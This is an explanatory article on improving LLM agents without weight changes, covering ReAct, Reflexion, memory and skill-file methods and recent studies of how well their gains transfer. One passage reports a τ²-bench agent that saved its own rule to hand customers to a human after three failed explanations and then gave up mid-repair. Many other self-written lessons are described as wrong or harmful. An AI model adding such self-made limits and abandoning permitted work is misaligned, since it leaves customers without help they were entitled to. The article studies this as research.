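# Prompted agents and trained agents: can an AI agent keep improving on long tasks without changing its weights?

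## What separates a prompted agent from a trained one?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task over many steps, seeing the result of each action before it chooses the next. Coding assistants that edit files, run tests and read error messages are the most familiar kind. An agent can improve in two ways. Developers can train the model further, which changes the numbers inside it. Alternatively, developers or the agent itself can leave the model unchanged and edit the text and code around it, such as the instructions, worked examples, notes from earlier attempts and tools. The second approach is quick, cheap and easy to inspect, but it is still unclear how much it can improve an agent on long, complex tasks.

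A language model takes in text and produces text in response. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and stay fixed while people use the model, and on the text in its context window, which limits how much it can read in one call. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls. The harness runs the model in a loop. It assembles the context, calls the model, carries out any action in the reply, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until the task ends or the step limit is reached. Some engineers use "harness" only for the code that runs this loop and "scaffold" for the prompts and tool descriptions. The broader usage, in which the harness is everything except the model, is more convenient for discussing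 where an agent's learning is stored.

### One episode in a simulated kitchen

The standard example of a prompted agent is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At any step, a ReAct agent can write a thought instead of taking an action. The thought changes nothing in the outside world, but it becomes part of the context the model reads when choosing its next step. The prompt includes one or two complete, human-written episodes to show the model the format.

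One of their published runs comes from ALFWorld, a text game set in simulated households. The agent is in a kitchen with six cabinets, three drawers, three countertops, a sink and various appliances, and it must put a clean knife on a countertop. In its first thought, it plans to find a knife, clean it at the sink and put it on a countertop. In its second, it lists the likely places for a knife and decides to start with cabinet 1. It then goes to each cabinet and drawer in turn, and the game reports what is visible there (a bowl, a bottle, a mug, several closed doors that the agent never opens). When it sees a knife on the second countertop, it notes the find in a third thought and decides to take it. After picking up the knife, it decides in a fourth thought to go to the sink. It cleans the knife there, notes in a last thought that only the countertop remains, and puts the knife on it. The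 run takes sixteen actions and five thoughts.

Yao and colleagues ran the same game with the thoughts removed from the examples. The agent found the knife faster, but then tried to clean it without walking to the sink. The game returned a message that nothing happened, and the agent went around the countertops repeating the same failed commands until the end. The researchers think a thought after picking up the knife would have put the next subgoal in the context. This is only one game, but thoughts also helped on average. With the best of six prompts, ReAct solved 71% of the games, and the version without thoughts solved 45%.

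### Two places where learning can sit

Yao and colleagues describe the agent as a policy, π(a_t | c_t), which assigns a probability to each possible action a_t given the context c_t. The context is every observation and action so far in the episode. ReAct changes this only slightly, by expanding the set of possible actions to include any piece of text. A thought is then an action that gets no observation back.

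For the question of learning it helps to write out two things which that notation leaves implicit:

π_θ(a | c, S)

Here θ is the model's weights, and S is the saved text and code that the harness uses in every episode: instructions, worked examples, notes, tool descriptions and control code. In the kitchen example, θ was the 540 billion weights of Google's PaLM model, S was the worked examples and the program that passed commands to the game, and c was whatever had happened so far in the episode.

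When the episode ends, c is lost and only θ and S remain. An agent that has learned through failure that it must stand at the sink before it can wash anything will have to learn this again next time, unless the lesson is stored in θ or S. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) makes the same split. It defines a policy as an agent's memory plus a choice of model parameters, and then changes only the memory. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), divides an agent by component into a model and a harness. The harness covers what the model observes, what enters its context, the control loop, the permitted actions, the stored state and the checks on results.

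Edits to an agent's text take effect immediately. In one failing ALFWorld run, Yao and colleagues deleted a false sentence from one of the agent's thoughts and added some hints to a later thought, and the run succeeded. Nobody can edit the weights θ this way mid-episode. Changing them takes training, which for agents increasingly means reinforcement learning.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from first action to outcome. The reward is its score, for instance 1 if the clean knife ends up on a countertop and 0 if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning (RL) runs the agent many times, scores the rollouts, adjusts the weights so that actions from high-reward rollouts become more likely, and then starts over with the new weights. It tries to raise the expected reward

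J(θ, S) = E[R(τ)],

which is the average reward R over the rollouts τ that the policy produces. In a simple version, every action in a rollout gets a push towards higher or lower probability in proportion to R(τ) − b, where b is the typical reward on that task. Suppose the agent tries the knife task eight times and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.25, so each action in the two successful rollouts gets a push of +0.75 and each action in the six failures a push of −0.25. (GRPO, the algorithm behind much recent agent training, starts from this kind of comparison within a group.) The method is crude in one respect. A pointless visit to a closed drawer gets the same push as picking up the knife, because a single score at the end can't tell them apart. It takes many rollouts for such accidents to average out, and the longer the task, the worse the problem.

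Imitation learning is the older way to set an agent's weights. Developers collect rollouts from an expert and train the model to reproduce the expert's action at each step. This needs no reward, but the agent trains on situations the expert reached, not those its own mistakes lead to.

So training raises J by moving θ. An agent whose weights stay fixed can raise it only by changing S.

### The result that made prompting attractive

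Before ReAct, building an agent for ALFWorld meant training one. The usual baseline was BUTLER, an imitation learner. *Asking Before Acting* (2023) describes it as using no large language model and needing a separate network for each type of task, each trained on 100,000 expert rollouts. In the best of eight tries, BUTLER solved 37% of the 134 test games. ReAct solved 71% by prompting PaLM with two worked examples per task type, without changing the model's weights.

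The second test was WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products, where the agent must find and buy an item that matches a written request. Given one worked example, ReAct succeeded 40.0% of the time. Imitation learning on 1,012 human rollouts had reached 29.1%, and adding RL on 10,587 training requests had left the rate at 28.7%. Yao and colleagues reported an advantage of 34 percentage points on ALFWorld and 10 on WebShop. These gains came from examples that a person could write by typing out their thoughts next to their actions, which is why prompting looked like the better approach.

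The margins were real, but the opponents were weak, and the ALFWorld figure slightly overstates ReAct's performance because 71% is the score of the best of six prompts. The average was 57%. More importantly, the comparison left out a competitor. A year earlier, Micheli and Fleuret, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers* (2021), had fine-tuned a small language model, GPT-2, on ALFWorld demonstrations and beaten the existing methods by 51 points. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote but exclude the result because that model trained on all the task types at once. This difference in protocol doesn't invalidate the result. *Plan, Eliminate, and Track* (2023) lists the fine-tuned GPT-2, trained on 3,553 demonstrations, at 91% and 95% on goals in the benchmark's standard wording. Its scores fell to 42% and 57% on goals that people had phrased in their own words, so its skill was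 narrow. Still, on ALFWorld's standard goals, a language model trained before ReAct existed scored higher than ReAct.

The *ReAct* paper contains evidence that training helps. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several Wikipedia passages, ReAct prompting got 27.4% of answers exactly right, while the best purpose-trained system got 67.5%. With the smaller PaLM models, of 8 and 62 billion weights, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods. After fine-tuning on 3,000 successful rollouts, it became the best of the four, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-weight model beat every prompting method on a model almost nine times its size. Yao and colleagues ended by proposing to combine ReAct with reinforcement learning.

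It is also unclear what the worked examples contributed. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) varied the ALFWorld prompts one feature at a time. When the examples showed a different household task from the one being tested, success fell sharply, even though the tasks share most of their actions. Putting all the thoughts at the start of the example instead of between actions raised success for three of the four models tested (GPT-4 went from 23.3% to 43.3%). For the same three, thoughts with no relevant content worked about as well as real ones. Verma and colleagues conclude that the agents were mostly retrieving from a near-identical example. Claude Opus fits that explanation less well, since its success fell from 56.6% to 30% when the thoughts lost their content. But the finding about the examples weakens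 the case for treating the 2022 result as proof that a little text in S can stand in for a general skill, because much of that text was close to a solution of the task being tested.

Trained agents now score far higher than the ones ReAct beat. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) used RL to train a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 or 7 billion weights, directly on ALFWorld and WebShop, and later papers follow the same approach. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reran four such RL methods on the 1.5-billion-weight model and got between 75.8% and 90.1% on ALFWorld. *TrajEvolve* (2026) reports 92.2% on ALFWorld and 71.9% on WebShop, also with 1.5 billion weights, and *TAPO* (2026) reaches 77.9% on WebShop with 7 billion. Human experts scored 59.6% on WebShop in the 2022 study.

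### Which agent, and which ceiling?

The same 2026 papers include prompted agents in their tables, and these look terrible. *STAPO* (2026) lists ReAct at 12.8% and 31.2% on ALFWorld for its two model sizes. It would be easy to conclude that the argument is over. But these scores are less independent than they look: the 31.2% reappears, with identical figures for every subtask, in *TrajEvolve*, and in *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), and the paper with the four reruns states that it took its prompting numbers from earlier reports. And whatever their origin, they concern one particular kind of fixed-weight agent. People who argue about prompting and training tend to have different agents in mind:

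- A model that nobody trained to act. PaLM in 2022 is the clear case. It had learned from text, and whatever it knew about operating in a household game beyond general knowledge came from S. The small Qwen models under a ReAct prompt are close to this.
- A model that its developers trained to act, and whose weights then stay fixed. Most leading agents today belong here. Guo and colleagues describe planning, tool use, checking and recovery from errors as behaviours that developers increasingly train into the parameters, and Hugging Face points to products such as Claude Code and Codex, where model and harness were designed together. A user can't touch θ, but θ already holds a great deal of practice.
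- A model trained on the target task itself, as when a Qwen model practises on ALFWorld and then sits a test on ALFWorld.

The 2026 tables mostly compare a model of the first kind with the same model after training of the third kind. They also include larger general-purpose models. *TrajEvolve* reports 45.3% for GPT-4o and 57.8% for Gemini-2.5-Pro on ALFWorld, but neither is a current frontier model, and neither had accumulated notes or tools. A coding agent that improves when someone writes it a better instruction file is an example of the middle case, where prior training and saved text work together. A 2022 result hinted that the two add up. ReAct prompting scored 78.4% on ALFWorld with a version of GPT-3 and 70.9% with PaLM, and Yao and colleagues thought this might be because GPT-3 had been trained to follow instructions.

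"Ceiling" is just as slippery. When someone claims that improvement without weight changes hits one, they could mean any of the following.

- A limit in principle: for the given θ, no S whatsoever would bring J(θ, S) up to the required level. This is a very strong claim. S may contain programs, and a program can do exactly what the model does badly, such as long arithmetic. A weaker and more plausible version is that a good enough S exists but the agent, with its fixed θ, would never manage to write it.
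- A plateau at any affordable budget: as the agent gathers experience and revises S, J(θ, S) flattens out, and no amount of further attempts that anyone would pay for moves it much. More might still help in theory.
- A level below what training reaches: at a matched budget, meaning the same number of attempts or the same compute, changing θ gets further than changing S. The fixed-weight agent may still be improving at that point.

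An agent can meet one of these three meanings without meeting the others. It might improve steadily for as long as anyone watches and still stay behind its trained counterpart, or it might plateau at a level that training doesn't beat either. The ALFWorld tables bear only loosely on the last meaning because the budgets don't match. RL learns from thousands of rollouts, while the ReAct prompt contains a couple of examples. The tables contain no evidence about whether ReAct plateaus, because S never changes in the ReAct rows and the agent has the same two examples on its hundredth game as on its first.

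## How does an agent improve without changing its weights?

A ReAct agent's prompt is the same after a failed game as it was before. The simplest remedy is to have the agent write down what went wrong and read the note before trying again, as Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023) does. Later methods save more than notes and edit what they save more carefully. All of these methods need some way to tell whether an attempt was any good, and whether they work depends heavily on that.

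### The Reflexion loop

Reflexion splits the work among an actor, an evaluator and a self-reflection model, which can all be the same language model with different prompts.

1. The actor attempts the task. On ALFWorld, the household game, the actor is a ReAct agent with the usual two worked examples.
2. The evaluator scores the attempt. It may compare an answer with an answer key, run tests on a program, or ask a language model for a verdict. ALFWorld only reports when a task is complete, so Shinn and colleagues wrote a rule that calls an attempt a failure once the agent has repeated an action with the same result more than three times, or has taken more than 30 actions.
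3. The self-reflection model reads the transcript, the score and any earlier reflections. It then writes a few sentences on what went wrong and what to do instead.
4. The harness adds this text to a memory, resets the environment and starts the actor again with the memory in its context.

The memory holds only the last one to three reflections because models in 2023 had short context windows. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the trials run out.

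Simple reinforcement learning penalises every action in a failed rollout equally. An agent that reflects on the failure can pick out the one bad action after a single attempt, but it may also blame the wrong one.

Each published Reflexion example contains one failure, so the following run is invented to show two. It takes place in the kitchen where the agent has to put a clean knife on a countertop.

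In the first attempt, the agent searches the cabinets, finds the knife on countertop 2, picks it up and tries to clean it there. Nothing happens, and the agent repeats the command until the evaluator's rule ends the attempt. The self-reflection model then writes: "I tried to clean the knife at countertop 2, but I should have been at the sink. Next time I will go straight to countertop 2, take the knife and carry it to the sink before cleaning it."

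In the second attempt, the agent has a clean knife after four actions. It then puts the knife in drawer 1, the game doesn't report success, and the agent wanders until it passes 30 actions. The new reflection reads: "The knife was clean, but I put it in a drawer and the task asks for a countertop. I will repeat the same steps up to the sink and then put the knife on countertop 1."

The third attempt starts with both reflections in the context. The agent takes the knife from countertop 2, cleans it at the sink and puts it on countertop 1. Over the three attempts, the saved text S grew by four sentences while the weights θ stayed the same.

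A reflection can help an agent even when the diagnosis in it is doubtful. In one published run, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then walked to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. In the next trial it went to desk 1, took the mug first anyway, turned on the lamp and succeeded. The agent ignored its own advice about the search order, but remembering where the lamp was helped it complete the task.

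### What Reflexion gained in 2023

On ALFWorld, the Reflexion agent solved 130 of the 134 games within 12 trials, a success rate 22 percentage points higher than that of a ReAct agent that retried without reflections. The ReAct agent stopped improving after six or seven trials. These results count a game as solved once any trial has solved it, so they aren't directly comparable with ReAct's 71% on a single attempt.

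Reflexion also added 20 points on 100 HotpotQA questions and raised GPT-4 from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. One HotpotQA experiment measured the effect of reflection separately from that of memory. Giving the agent the transcript of its last attempt raised its score, and adding a written reflection raised it by another 8 points.

Shinn and colleagues also reported where the method failed:

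- On WebShop, the simulated online shop, they stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improvement and its reflections weren't useful. They concluded that Reflexion can't solve tasks that need a lot of varied exploration.
- On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the score fell from 80.1% to 77.1%.
- With StarChat-beta, a much weaker model than GPT-4, HumanEval accuracy was 26% with or without Reflexion.

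Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the study in *MAR* and got similar results on HumanEval (89.4%) but smaller gains on HotpotQA, where GPT-3.5 rose from 32% to 44% over five trials. They compare this with a rise from 34% to 51% in the original. The basic effect seems real, though its size varies.

### What later agents save

Reflexion's update is one case of a general rule:

S_{t+1} = U(S_t, E_t)

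S_t is the saved text and code after t updates, and E_t is the new evidence, such as transcripts, scores and error messages. U is the update procedure, usually a language model with instructions plus ordinary code. In Reflexion, U appends a reflection and drops the oldest one when the memory is full. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes training in a similar way, with the weights θ_t in place of S_t. It describes weight updates as slower but more stable, and updates to prompts, memory, tools and control code as faster and easier to reverse.

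A Reflexion note applies to only one task. For example, a note that the knife is on countertop 2 is useful only in that kitchen. Later methods try to save information that the agent can use in other tasks.

The method most similar to Reflexion is the memory described in *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025). Each item in the memory has a title, a one-sentence description and a few lines of strategy, without the details of the original task. When a new task arrives, the harness looks up past tasks with similar wording and puts their items into the agent's instructions. Afterwards a language model judges whether the run succeeded, extracts new items from the transcript (strategies from a success, warnings from a failure), and adds them to the memory. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, this raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8% and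 that of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 46.7% to 53.9%. On the shopping tasks, memory built from successes alone gave a success rate of 46.5%, and adding failures raised it to 49.7%. An older method that stores successful routines did worse when the researchers also gave it failures.

Adding items is safe but makes the memory grow. Having the model rewrite the whole memory now and then can shorten it, but can also badly hurt accuracy. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) followed one agent on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email. After 60 updates, the agent's notes were 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and its accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model compressed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no notes.

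Zhang and colleagues' own method, ACE, avoids full rewrites. It keeps a "playbook" of separate bullets, each with an identifier and counters for how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. One model attempts the task, another draws lessons from the transcript, and a third turns the lessons into a few new or changed bullets. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook and removes near-duplicates, so no model can lose details by summarising the whole playbook. With DeepSeek-V3.1 in all three roles, ACE raised the AppWorld average from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA, which evolves a single prompt, reached 46.4%. ACE still reached 55.1% without the separate lesson-drawing step and the repeated passes over the training tasks, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from accumulating detailed notes without losing them.

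Skill files are a more formal kind of artifact. A skill is a folder with a main instruction file and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. According to *Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), an agent loads only the skill's name and a short description at startup, the full instructions when the skill becomes relevant, and the other files on demand. An agent can therefore have many skills without filling its context.

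Optimizing a skill looks a lot like training. *GraphSkillEvo* (2026) defines the goal as finding the skill s that maximizes the average score

J_D(s) = (1/|D|) Σ_{x∈D} r_{x,s},

where D is a set of tasks and r_{x,s} is the score on task x with skill s. The model and harness stay fixed. Training tasks supply the transcripts from which an optimizer proposes edits, separate validation tasks measure whether an edited skill is better, and a third set serves for the final test. *SkillOpt* (2026) adds a limit on how much each edit may change and a list of rejected edits. It ends up with files of under 2,000 tokens, built from just one to four accepted edits.

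Some of this machinery may be unnecessary. In *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026), researchers saved the raw transcripts from a first batch of runs as text files and told GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to find recurring failures and patch the skill files directly. Copilot made its edits without validation, and the edited skills beat four full passes of SkillOpt on two benchmarks. Two benchmarks are limited evidence, but a capable model with file access and complete logs seems to be a strong baseline. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) instead lets the procedure U evolve along with the notes it produces. It reports higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer rollouts.

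The same rule applies to tools. The model reads a tool's description before deciding whether and how to call the tool. If the agent keeps sending dates in the wrong format to a booking tool, an update can add the right format to the description or change the tool's code to accept both formats. Ren and colleagues also include methods that learn which tool to use for a task and methods that create new tools.

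A second agent can revise larger parts of the harness. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Recuris, in which the second agent can edit the skills, the format the first agent uses to track its goals, the rule for when a skill enters the context, and the checks that decide whether a goal is complete. The second agent reads a detailed log of failed runs, attributes each failure to one of these components and patches only the components at fault. Recuris keeps the patch if it fixes the failed tasks without making the first agent worse on a held-out development set. With the detailed log, the second agent identified the responsible component 64.8% of the time, compared with 13.0% when it saw only whether the run had succeeded.

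One of these components works mid-task. When the agent drafts a call that would change something, such as a customer's order, the harness holds the call back, reports that it hasn't run, and supplies the skill for that tool. The agent then drafts the call again with the relevant instructions in its context. On retail tasks from τ²-bench, which tests tool use in dialogue with a customer, Claude Opus 5 completed 72.4% of the tasks without Recuris and 87.9% with it, while GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 58.3% to 76.1%. So even models trained extensively as agents can gain a lot from changes to S. However, some of this gain comes from the goal tracking that Yu and colleagues designed themselves, rather than from learning from experience.

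### Where the feedback comes from

U can only be as good as E_t. An experiment by Shinn and colleagues shows this by removing one part of Reflexion at a time on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and Reflexion with both tests and written reflections solved 68%. Without the reflections, the agent solved 60%, the same as GPT-4 alone. Without the tests, it solved only 52%, because it couldn't tell when its program was already correct and kept making harmful edits.

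The model wrote these tests itself, so they fall somewhere between outside feedback and self-judgement. The computer runs the program, but the model supplies the expected outputs, which may be wrong. This explains the loss on MBPP, where 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were incorrect, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The agent submitted the incorrect programs without checking them further.

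Even an outside score can mislead an agent. Ozer and colleagues describe a HotpotQA question about a brewery in Escondido, California. The agent answered "Stone Brewing Co", but the answer key had "Stone Brewing", and the evaluator accepted only exact matches, so it marked the answer wrong. The agent reflected on its supposed mistake and kept searching. On the fifth trial it ran out of actions without giving an answer.

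*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, published by Huang, Chen and colleagues in October 2023, states the sceptical position in its title. Reflexion's gains on HotpotQA don't contradict it, because the evaluator compared every answer with the key, so the agent always learned whether it had been right. An agent answering a real user's question would not. The replication by Ozer and colleagues also supports the sceptics, because reflections often restated the original error or defended it with more bad reasoning. One task was to sum the squares of the odd numbers in a list, in a function confusingly named `double_the_difference`. After a failure, the reflection was based on the function's name and contained an instruction to double the difference between the elements. Ozer and colleagues then replaced the single reflecting model with several critics that debate the failure.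 Accuracy on HumanEval with GPT-3.5 rose from 76.4% to 82.6%, with about three times as many model calls, but on HotpotQA it rose only from 44% to 47%.

Later work suggests that the sceptical claim is too broad for agents. ReasoningBank relies on a language model's verdicts without any answer key. On the shopping tasks, those verdicts were right only 72.7% of the time, yet the memory still helped. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different quality, success rates were similar for judge accuracies between 70% and 90%, although perfect verdicts worked best. I think this is because of how the agent uses the verdict. A wrong verdict in Reflexion makes the agent abandon a correct answer or keep a false one, whereas in ReasoningBank it produces one dubious piece of advice among many. The judge also has more evidence than a model rereading its own argument, because the transcript it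 reads is full of responses from real web pages.

The ACE experiments allow a more direct comparison, because Zhang and colleagues ran the method both with and without giving the correct answers to the model that draws the lessons. They used AppWorld and two financial benchmarks: FiNER, where the model labels items in financial documents, and Formula, where it calculates financial quantities.

| Benchmark | No playbook | ACE with correct answers | ACE without them |
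|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (average) | 42.4% | 59.4% | 57.2% |
| FiNER | 70.7% | 78.3% | 71.1% |
| Formula | 67.5% | 85.5% | 83.0% |

Having the correct answers makes little difference on AppWorld, since code that fails usually produces an error the model can learn from. A wrong label in a financial document produces no error, and on FiNER nearly all of the gain disappears without the correct answers. When ACE updated its playbook during the FiNER test without them, accuracy fell to 67.3%, below the level with no playbook. The Formula result is harder to explain, but perhaps a faulty calculation is easier to notice on rereading than a wrong label.

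Good feedback is still not enough if the model can't turn it into better actions. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models, with 8 to 70 billion weights, on four small games that return a reward after every move. The models reflected after each step. Some runs also added a planner that looks up to three moves ahead, or a set of written rules that carries over between episodes. In the runs with rules, the harness changed one rule after each episode and kept the change only if the next episode scored higher.

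The results were erratic. On rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, the evolving rules raised the median score of the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, from 17 to 26, above the 22 that the 70-billion-weight model scored without help. But the three runs behind that median ranged from 12 to 36. On a simple choice between two slot machines, the planner lowered the small model's score from 40 to 34, because the extra advice kept it trying the worse machine. The largest model got worse at the Tower of Hanoi disk-moving puzzle when it reflected. These models are old and small by current standards, so the scores are weak evidence about today's agents. Still, the instability is a reason to be cautious about keeping a rule after one good episode, which could easily have been luck.

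Wong and colleagues looked more closely at the Hanoi puzzle with a 12-billion-weight model. With two disks, the plain agent solved 2% of episodes, reflection raised this to 20%, and reflection plus evolving rules raised it to 42%. Random moves solved 32%, but that score varied between 32% and 56% across conditions, so small differences here are not meaningful. Listing the legal moves in the prompt raised the plain agent's score from 2% to 44%, about the same as reflection plus evolving rules. With three disks, no combination of reflection, rules, planning, extra rewards and move lists got the agent above 4%.

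## Do lessons from past attempts help on new tasks?

Reflexion's success on ALFWorld came from retrying games the agent had already failed. An agent gets better at its work in general only if its notes also raise its score on held-out tasks, meaning tasks that weren't used to write the notes.

So there are two things to measure. Repair is the share of failed tasks that the agent solves on a retry, with notes drawn from those failures. Transfer is the change in the average score on a held-out set H,

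J_H(θ, S_t) − J_H(θ, S_0),

where S_0 is the saved text before any updates. ReasoningBank and ACE both showed positive transfer, but their agents could also learn from attempts that went well.

### Learning from failures alone

An agent that is new to a difficult job may have no successes to learn from. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, built an experiment around that situation. For each model, they ran a plain ReAct agent on a pool of tasks three times and kept only the tasks that it failed every time. The agent then worked through these tasks in order, starting with no notes, and updated its saved text by the rule

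S_t = U(S_{t−1}, τ_t) if attempt t failed, and S_t = S_{t−1} if it succeeded,

where τ_t is the transcript of the attempt. Neither the agent nor the model that wrote the updates saw the official verdict, a score or a correct answer. They did see whatever the environment returned, including error messages.

The experiment tested ReasoningBank, SkillOpt and Evo-Harness, three methods that leave the model's weights fixed. Evo-Harness collects candidate lessons from failed runs, records when each should apply, and merges them after every batch into general strategies and procedures for particular kinds of task. The ten models ranged from a Qwen3.5 with 4 billion weights to GPT-5.6 Sol, though not every model ran with every method. The tasks came from four environments, ALFWorld, WebShop and corrected versions of τ²-bench and WebArena.

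After each update, the agent made one more attempt at the tasks the update was based on, and Zhao and colleagues used these attempts to calculate the repair rate. They also periodically froze the notes and tested the agent on held-out tasks, such as 134 unseen ALFWorld games and 100 τ²-bench tasks.

The agents fixed some of their failures when they retried. On the WebArena sites, between 3.5% and 15.4% of retries succeeded, and on WebShop the average retry score was between 2.5 and 11.8 out of 100. Some of this may be luck, since an agent that has failed a task several times can still succeed on the next try.

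Held-out scores mostly stayed flat or fell. On WebArena's Reddit site, a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion weights repaired 11.1% of its source tasks while its held-out success rate fell from 55.6% to 48.1%. The 4-billion-weight model fell from 25.9% to 7.4% on the same site. The site has only 27 held-out tasks, so these drops are from 15 solved tasks to 13 and from 7 to 2. On WebShop, GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness dropped from 31.1 to 23.8. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt, which rose from 21.6 to 32.2 on WebShop but got worse on held-out ALFWorld games.

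Zhao and colleagues extended the ALFWorld run to 800 tasks for three models to test whether the agents just needed more experience. Qwen3.5-27B with Evo-Harness declined further on held-out games and Qwen3.5-4B with SkillOpt levelled off, although both kept solving some of the games they had previously failed. For agents that learn only from failures, this looks like a plateau at a practical budget, though the results can't rule out a later rise.

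### Wrong lessons, and correct ones that don't transfer

Many of the notes were wrong. Three paid annotators compared updates with the transcripts they were based on and looked for four kinds of error. A single update could contain more than one kind. The table gives the range of error rates across methods and environments. GPT-5.6 Sol ran only with Evo-Harness in this analysis.

| Error in the update | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
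|---|---|---|
| Credits a step that contributed to the failure | 27.9–43.8% | 19.7–31.7% |
| Misses the real cause or invents one | 31.3–53.2% | 24.6–39.0% |
| Drops a condition or overstates the evidence | 23.9–35.1% | 19.5–26.2% |
| Gives a harmful instruction for future tasks | 32.6–43.2% | 23.0–26.8% |

In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It spent 20 steps going through ten drawers, saw the statue on the first shelf, left it there to search for the lamp, and ran out of steps. In the resulting memory item, the agent praised its search for having found the statue and advised future agents to finish every container of one type before trying another, the same habit that had used up its steps.

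A saved rule may have done more harm on a phone-support task in τ²-bench. After one failed conversation, the agent saved a rule to stop troubleshooting and transfer the customer to a human after three unsuccessful explanations. In a later conversation, a customer asked which buttons to press. The agent had planned to guide the customer through the setting, but it recalled the rule and transferred the call with several repairs still to do. In another conversation, the agent confused the customer by describing internal diagnostic functions as if they were items in the phone's menu, then used that confusion as its reason to give up. Zhao and colleagues didn't rerun these conversations without the rule, so the agent might have failed anyway.

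Removing the wrong notes didn't solve the problem. Keeping only the notes that people had checked and found correct modestly improved repair in all five combinations of model, method and environment tested. But in four of the five, the final held-out score was still no better than with no notes. The correct notes were too closely tied to the steps and conditions of the tasks they came from.

Zhao and colleagues then changed what Qwen3.5-27B could learn from. Showing it the official verdicts, in some cases with the actions it should have taken, raised held-out scores a little. Letting it return to the environment for 5, 10 or 20 turns to investigate a failure also raised them a little, and the number of turns made little difference. Learning from successful attempts helped much more, even without the official verdicts. A mixture of successes and failures usually led to lower scores than successes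 alone.

Successes may have helped more because a successful transcript contains a whole procedure that works, while a failure at best rules out one way of doing the task. But the comparison is confounded by task difficulty, because the successes came from tasks the model had solved in all three preliminary runs and the failures from tasks it had never solved. An agent may write more useful notes about tasks it already does well. The result also seems to conflict with ReasoningBank's own experiments, in which adding failures to a memory of successes helped. Failures may be useful mainly when the agent can compare them with attempts that worked.

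### How much of a gain comes from reading the failures?

Even when notes raise held-out scores, the agent's experience may not be the reason. A model that writes many versions of a note and keeps whichever scores best can improve an agent without reading any transcripts. *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (Mitra and Saluja, 2026) measured this effect with a control that most earlier studies lacked.

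The agent was Qwen3.5-9B with its reasoning mode switched off. A larger teacher model wrote short lessons for it, each describing a situation and an action to take. The teacher proposed a text, the harness tested it on validation cases, and the loop kept or reverted the change. The control condition used the same teacher, loop, prompts, budget limits and validation feedback, but replaced the agent's transcripts with a fixed sentence.

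The main test used 2,997 isolated decisions from generated retail conversations. Each conversation stopped where the agent had to make a choice with a fixed correct answer, such as whether to change an address or ask a question first.

| Notes for the agent | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None (standard harness) | 70.3% |
| Written without seeing the agent's failures | 76.8% |
| Written from the agent's failures | 80.9% |

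Searching without reading the failures therefore produced about 60% of the total gain. Reading the failures added 4.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 5.7. The interval excludes zero, but the estimate is below the 5 points that Mitra and Saluja had preregistered as the smallest gain worth having.

The task descriptions also gave both teachers the rules the agent was supposed to follow. The control's entire gain came from one of the three types of decision, where the description stated the rule. So the experiment shows that a teacher can phrase a known rule so that a small model will follow it, and that seeing the model's mistakes helps the teacher phrase it. It doesn't show whether the teacher could have discovered the rule from the failures.

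The gain disappeared in full conversations. On 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, with four trials each, the agent succeeded 82.9% of the time with the standard harness and 81.6% with the lessons. The interval for the difference runs from −5.9 to +3.3 points, so a small benefit remains possible. The lessons did stop the agent from changing the items in an order before the address, which it had done in 6 of the 456 conversations without them. But that is only 1.3% of conversations, so eliminating this mistake could hardly have moved the overall score. Tests of isolated decisions place the agent at a point where the lesson applies, which a full conversation may never reach.

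Mitra and Saluja also tested lessons on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), where the agent has to make the right sequence of function calls. They switched candidate lessons on and off at random and admitted only those with a credible gain and little sign of harm. None of the eight lessons written from failures passed. One lesson written without using failures did pass, and it told the agent to check the current directory when it is unknown. It gained an estimated 4.9 points in screening but lost 0.3 points on 240 held-out cases. With a neutral note that said only that it could call functions and should handle each request in turn, the agent scored 4.5 points above the standard harness, a larger gain than with either set of lessons. That comparison was exploratory, but it raises the possibility that some gains come from adding any note at all.

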